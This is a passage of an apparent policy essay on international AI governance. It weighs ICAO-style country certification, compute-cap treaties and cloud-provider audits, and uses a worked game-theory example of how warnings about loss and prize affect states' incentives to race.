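Governments could exempt military aircraft from the Chicago Convention because a fighter and an airliner are different machines. But the same AI model can write a company's software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell to the public.

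A treaty could still exempt military uses of existing models while limiting the training of new ones. But a limit on training would also hold back the next generation of military AI, so it would require far more of defence ministries than the aviation treaty did. The Chatham House (2026) paper on crises states, "Geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual constraints on military capabilities." The biological weapons and test ban treaties are counterexamples, though in both cases the rivals kept other weapons they valued more.

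A cap would also affect the two leading countries differently. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, while Raschka's comparison suggests it is nearer three. A cap on training would let China catch up to the limit, so Washington would give up its lead. If the agreement also froze the number of chips, Beijing might see it as permanent second place. According to research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. A shrinking American lead might make AI more like that situation. However, the same review describes a model in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, because neither can risk slowing down.

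### Leverage and speed

Control of chips gives the United States and its allies leverage like that of the ozone treaty's trade ban. Such leverage encourages a country to accept rules only if doing so restores trade. A country outside the ozone treaty could regain trade by joining or by showing that it had made equivalent cuts. Accepting a safety standard would not let China buy the chips that Washington withholds, because Washington withholds them to keep its lead.

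Using chips this way may also weaken the leverage they provide. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after official Nvidia exports paused. The World Internet Conference report argues that export controls may damage the technological lead of the countries that impose them. Many of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, which have an interest in saying so, but Huawei's growth supports part of the argument.

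AI differs most from all three precedents in its speed. AISI finds that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. The ozone treaty's members review their controls at least every four years. At AISI's rate, performance would double six times in the four years that can pass between reviews, a 64-fold increase. Even ICAO's fairly quick change to the rule on collision alarms took sixteen months after the Überlingen crash, enough time for two doublings.

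### Certifying countries, as in aviation

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization based largely on ICAO. Governments would agree on minimum standards, and each would license and inspect its own developers. The organisation would then certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

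Under the proposal, a country could lose its certificate by failing to enforce the bans, so members could avoid enforcing them only by acting together. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, so frontier countries would expose fewer secrets than under international inspection. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major countries could start without waiting for the rest.

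*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar body and suggests it could help countries with weak regulators meet the standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) expects companies to seek certification even without import bans, because it would let them enter foreign markets with fewer repeated checks.

Restrictions on AI would be hard to enforce at borders. Officials can turn away an aircraft, but they cannot tell whether a foreign AI model designed the valve in a shipment of pumps. Companies now use AI so widely that a strict ban would cover almost everything, while a narrow one would be easy to evade. The pressure would also fall mostly on weaker countries, as it does in aviation. Japan could block new Thai flights with little harm to itself, but few governments could stop using American software.

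Within those limits, certification could address risks from commercial AI, such as unsafe products and weak safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. If the standards covered internal testing, it could also address the kind of carelessness that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It would not cover military AI, which the proposal excludes, or open models that people have already downloaded.

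### Schedules and expert panels, as with ozone

The ozone treaty covered a short list of named chemicals, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes part of its success to that clear scope. Miotti (2023) tried to give AI a similarly clear scope in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The draft treaty bans civilian and military systems whose training took more than 10^24 calculations, and requires safeguards for those above 10^21. Governments would review the limits every year and normally lower them as methods improved.

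Miotti's draft is much more drastic than the 1987 ozone treaty. The first ozone controls froze CFCs at the previous year's level, whereas the draft caps training compute well below what OpenAI had already used for GPT-4, by outside estimates, and would ban even possessing such a model. It also forbids "human-level" AI, and governments would argue over that definition far longer than they argued over the definition of a halon.

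Finke would run the schedule in the opposite direction, with a cap on compute that rises in steps as safety improves. He reviewed the exit terms of various arms, climate and ozone treaties and found none that specified what success would end the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed first period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Only about a quarter of the 86 agreements in one study had shorter notice periods.

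The two schedules are less opposed than they look. A workable treaty would have to allow for lowering the cap when training methods improve and raising it when safety methods do.

An expert panel on AI would have a harder job than the ozone panels. A chemist could tell Robert Reinstein whether a particular molecule harmed ozone, but an AI council might have to estimate the chance of human extinction. Finke expects governments to disagree with the council about how to weigh that risk against dangers such as mass unemployment. He suggests giving it narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove mathematically that a system meets a safety requirement.

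A cap on training could slow the arrival of more capable systems, civilian or military, and so reduce the risk of losing control of them. Progress would continue under the cap because methods and data would keep improving. The cap also would not reduce the harm from models that already exist.

These proposals depend more on how governments see the danger than certification does, since Trager and colleagues' scheme needs only agreement on minimum standards. Finke assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft for governments to use "if they recognized the dangers". Proposals for deep limits therefore seem to rest on the view that such limits require something close to an emergency, though an assumption in a proposal is not evidence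 that they do.

### Technical standards, as on the internet

AI developers already coordinate much as internet engineers do. Many have adopted the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, to connect models to other software, because a connector that works with only one company's model is less useful. Similar standards could specify how an AI agent identifies itself to a website, or how laboratories report test results so others can compare them. These would help reduce impersonation and fraud, and make evidence about risk clearer.

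They would do little about a race. A safety test that delays a product costs the developer money and mostly protects other people. Checking other networks' routes on the internet also mostly protects others.

The power of browser makers suggests a stronger version. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle refused to run any large model that had not passed an audit, few developers could ignore them. But Google competes with these developers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions in them, so they would have much more to lose by enforcing the rule than a browser maker had by punishing Symantec. Developers that own their chips or use Chinese data centres would escape the audit requirement, and no government would have accepted an obligation.

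*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes another class of dangers, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, which can arise even if every AI system behaves as intended. None of these proposals does much to address such dangers. Certification and technical standards would help safe AI spread faster, and a treaty that left a few licensed developers in charge could concentrate power further.

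### Raising the loss or raising the prize

The worked example in the opening section can show how different warnings might affect the chances of any of these treaties. In that example, racing was worth 12 to each state, and each racer added a 10 percent chance of an accident in which each state would lose L. A treaty was worth having when L was between 60 and 120.

By the same reasoning, for any prize g, both states prefer a mutual halt above a threshold of 5g, and each holds back without a treaty above 10g. If talk of beating a rival raises the prize from 12 to 25, the first threshold rises from 60 to 125 and the second from 120 to 250.

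| Believed loss L | Prize of 12 | Prize of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Both race, and no treaty is worth having | Both race, and no treaty is worth having |
| 90 | A treaty helps if the penalty for cheating is above 3 | Both race, and no treaty is worth having |
| 150 | Each holds back without a treaty | A treaty helps if the penalty for cheating is above 10 |
| 300 | Each holds back without a treaty | Each holds back without a treaty |

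A speech can easily raise listeners' estimates of both the loss and the prize. A minister might warn that AI could escape human control, then add that the country must therefore build it before its rival does. If listeners' estimate of the loss rises from 50 to 90 and their estimate of the prize from 12 to 25, each state now expects to gain 7 when both race, so neither has a reason to sign a treaty, even though both are more frightened than before. If the estimate of the prize had stayed at 12, the warning alone would have made a treaty worth negotiating.

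A treaty is useful when the loss, L, is between five and ten times the prize, g. A warning therefore helps bring states into that range only if it raises the believed loss by a larger proportion than the prize. This is a reason to prefer humanity securitization to national securitization.

The example leaves out the fear of falling behind. Suppose the prize is 12, L is 150, and a state that holds back while its rival races also loses 8 in security. If its rival holds back, a state gets 0 by holding back and −3 by racing, so it holds back. If its rival races, it gets −23 by holding back and −18 by racing, so it races. Each state does best by doing what the other does, as in a coordination game. It is stable for both to hold back or for both to race, but both are far worse off if they race.

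In that situation neither state wants to cheat on a partner that is holding back, so they need a way to verify each other's restraint rather than penalties. Reliable monitoring of data centres could therefore help more than any warning. National securitization also makes this problem worse. If it raises the harm of being left behind from 8 to 20, the range of L in which mistrust alone can cause a race widens from 120–200 to 120–320.

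With five states and no cost of falling behind, each still races if L is below 120, but all five would be better off halting together if L is above 24. With more states, the range in which a treaty would help is much wider, and more states might break it.

The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker with one estimate of the danger. In practice, AI companies collect much of the prize while the public bears much of the loss, and officials who disagree about both have to settle on a policy. It is also unclear how much speeches change what those officials believe. A government may use the language of rivalry because it already thinks AI will decide the balance of power, in which case changing its rhetoric would leave the prize in the model at 25.
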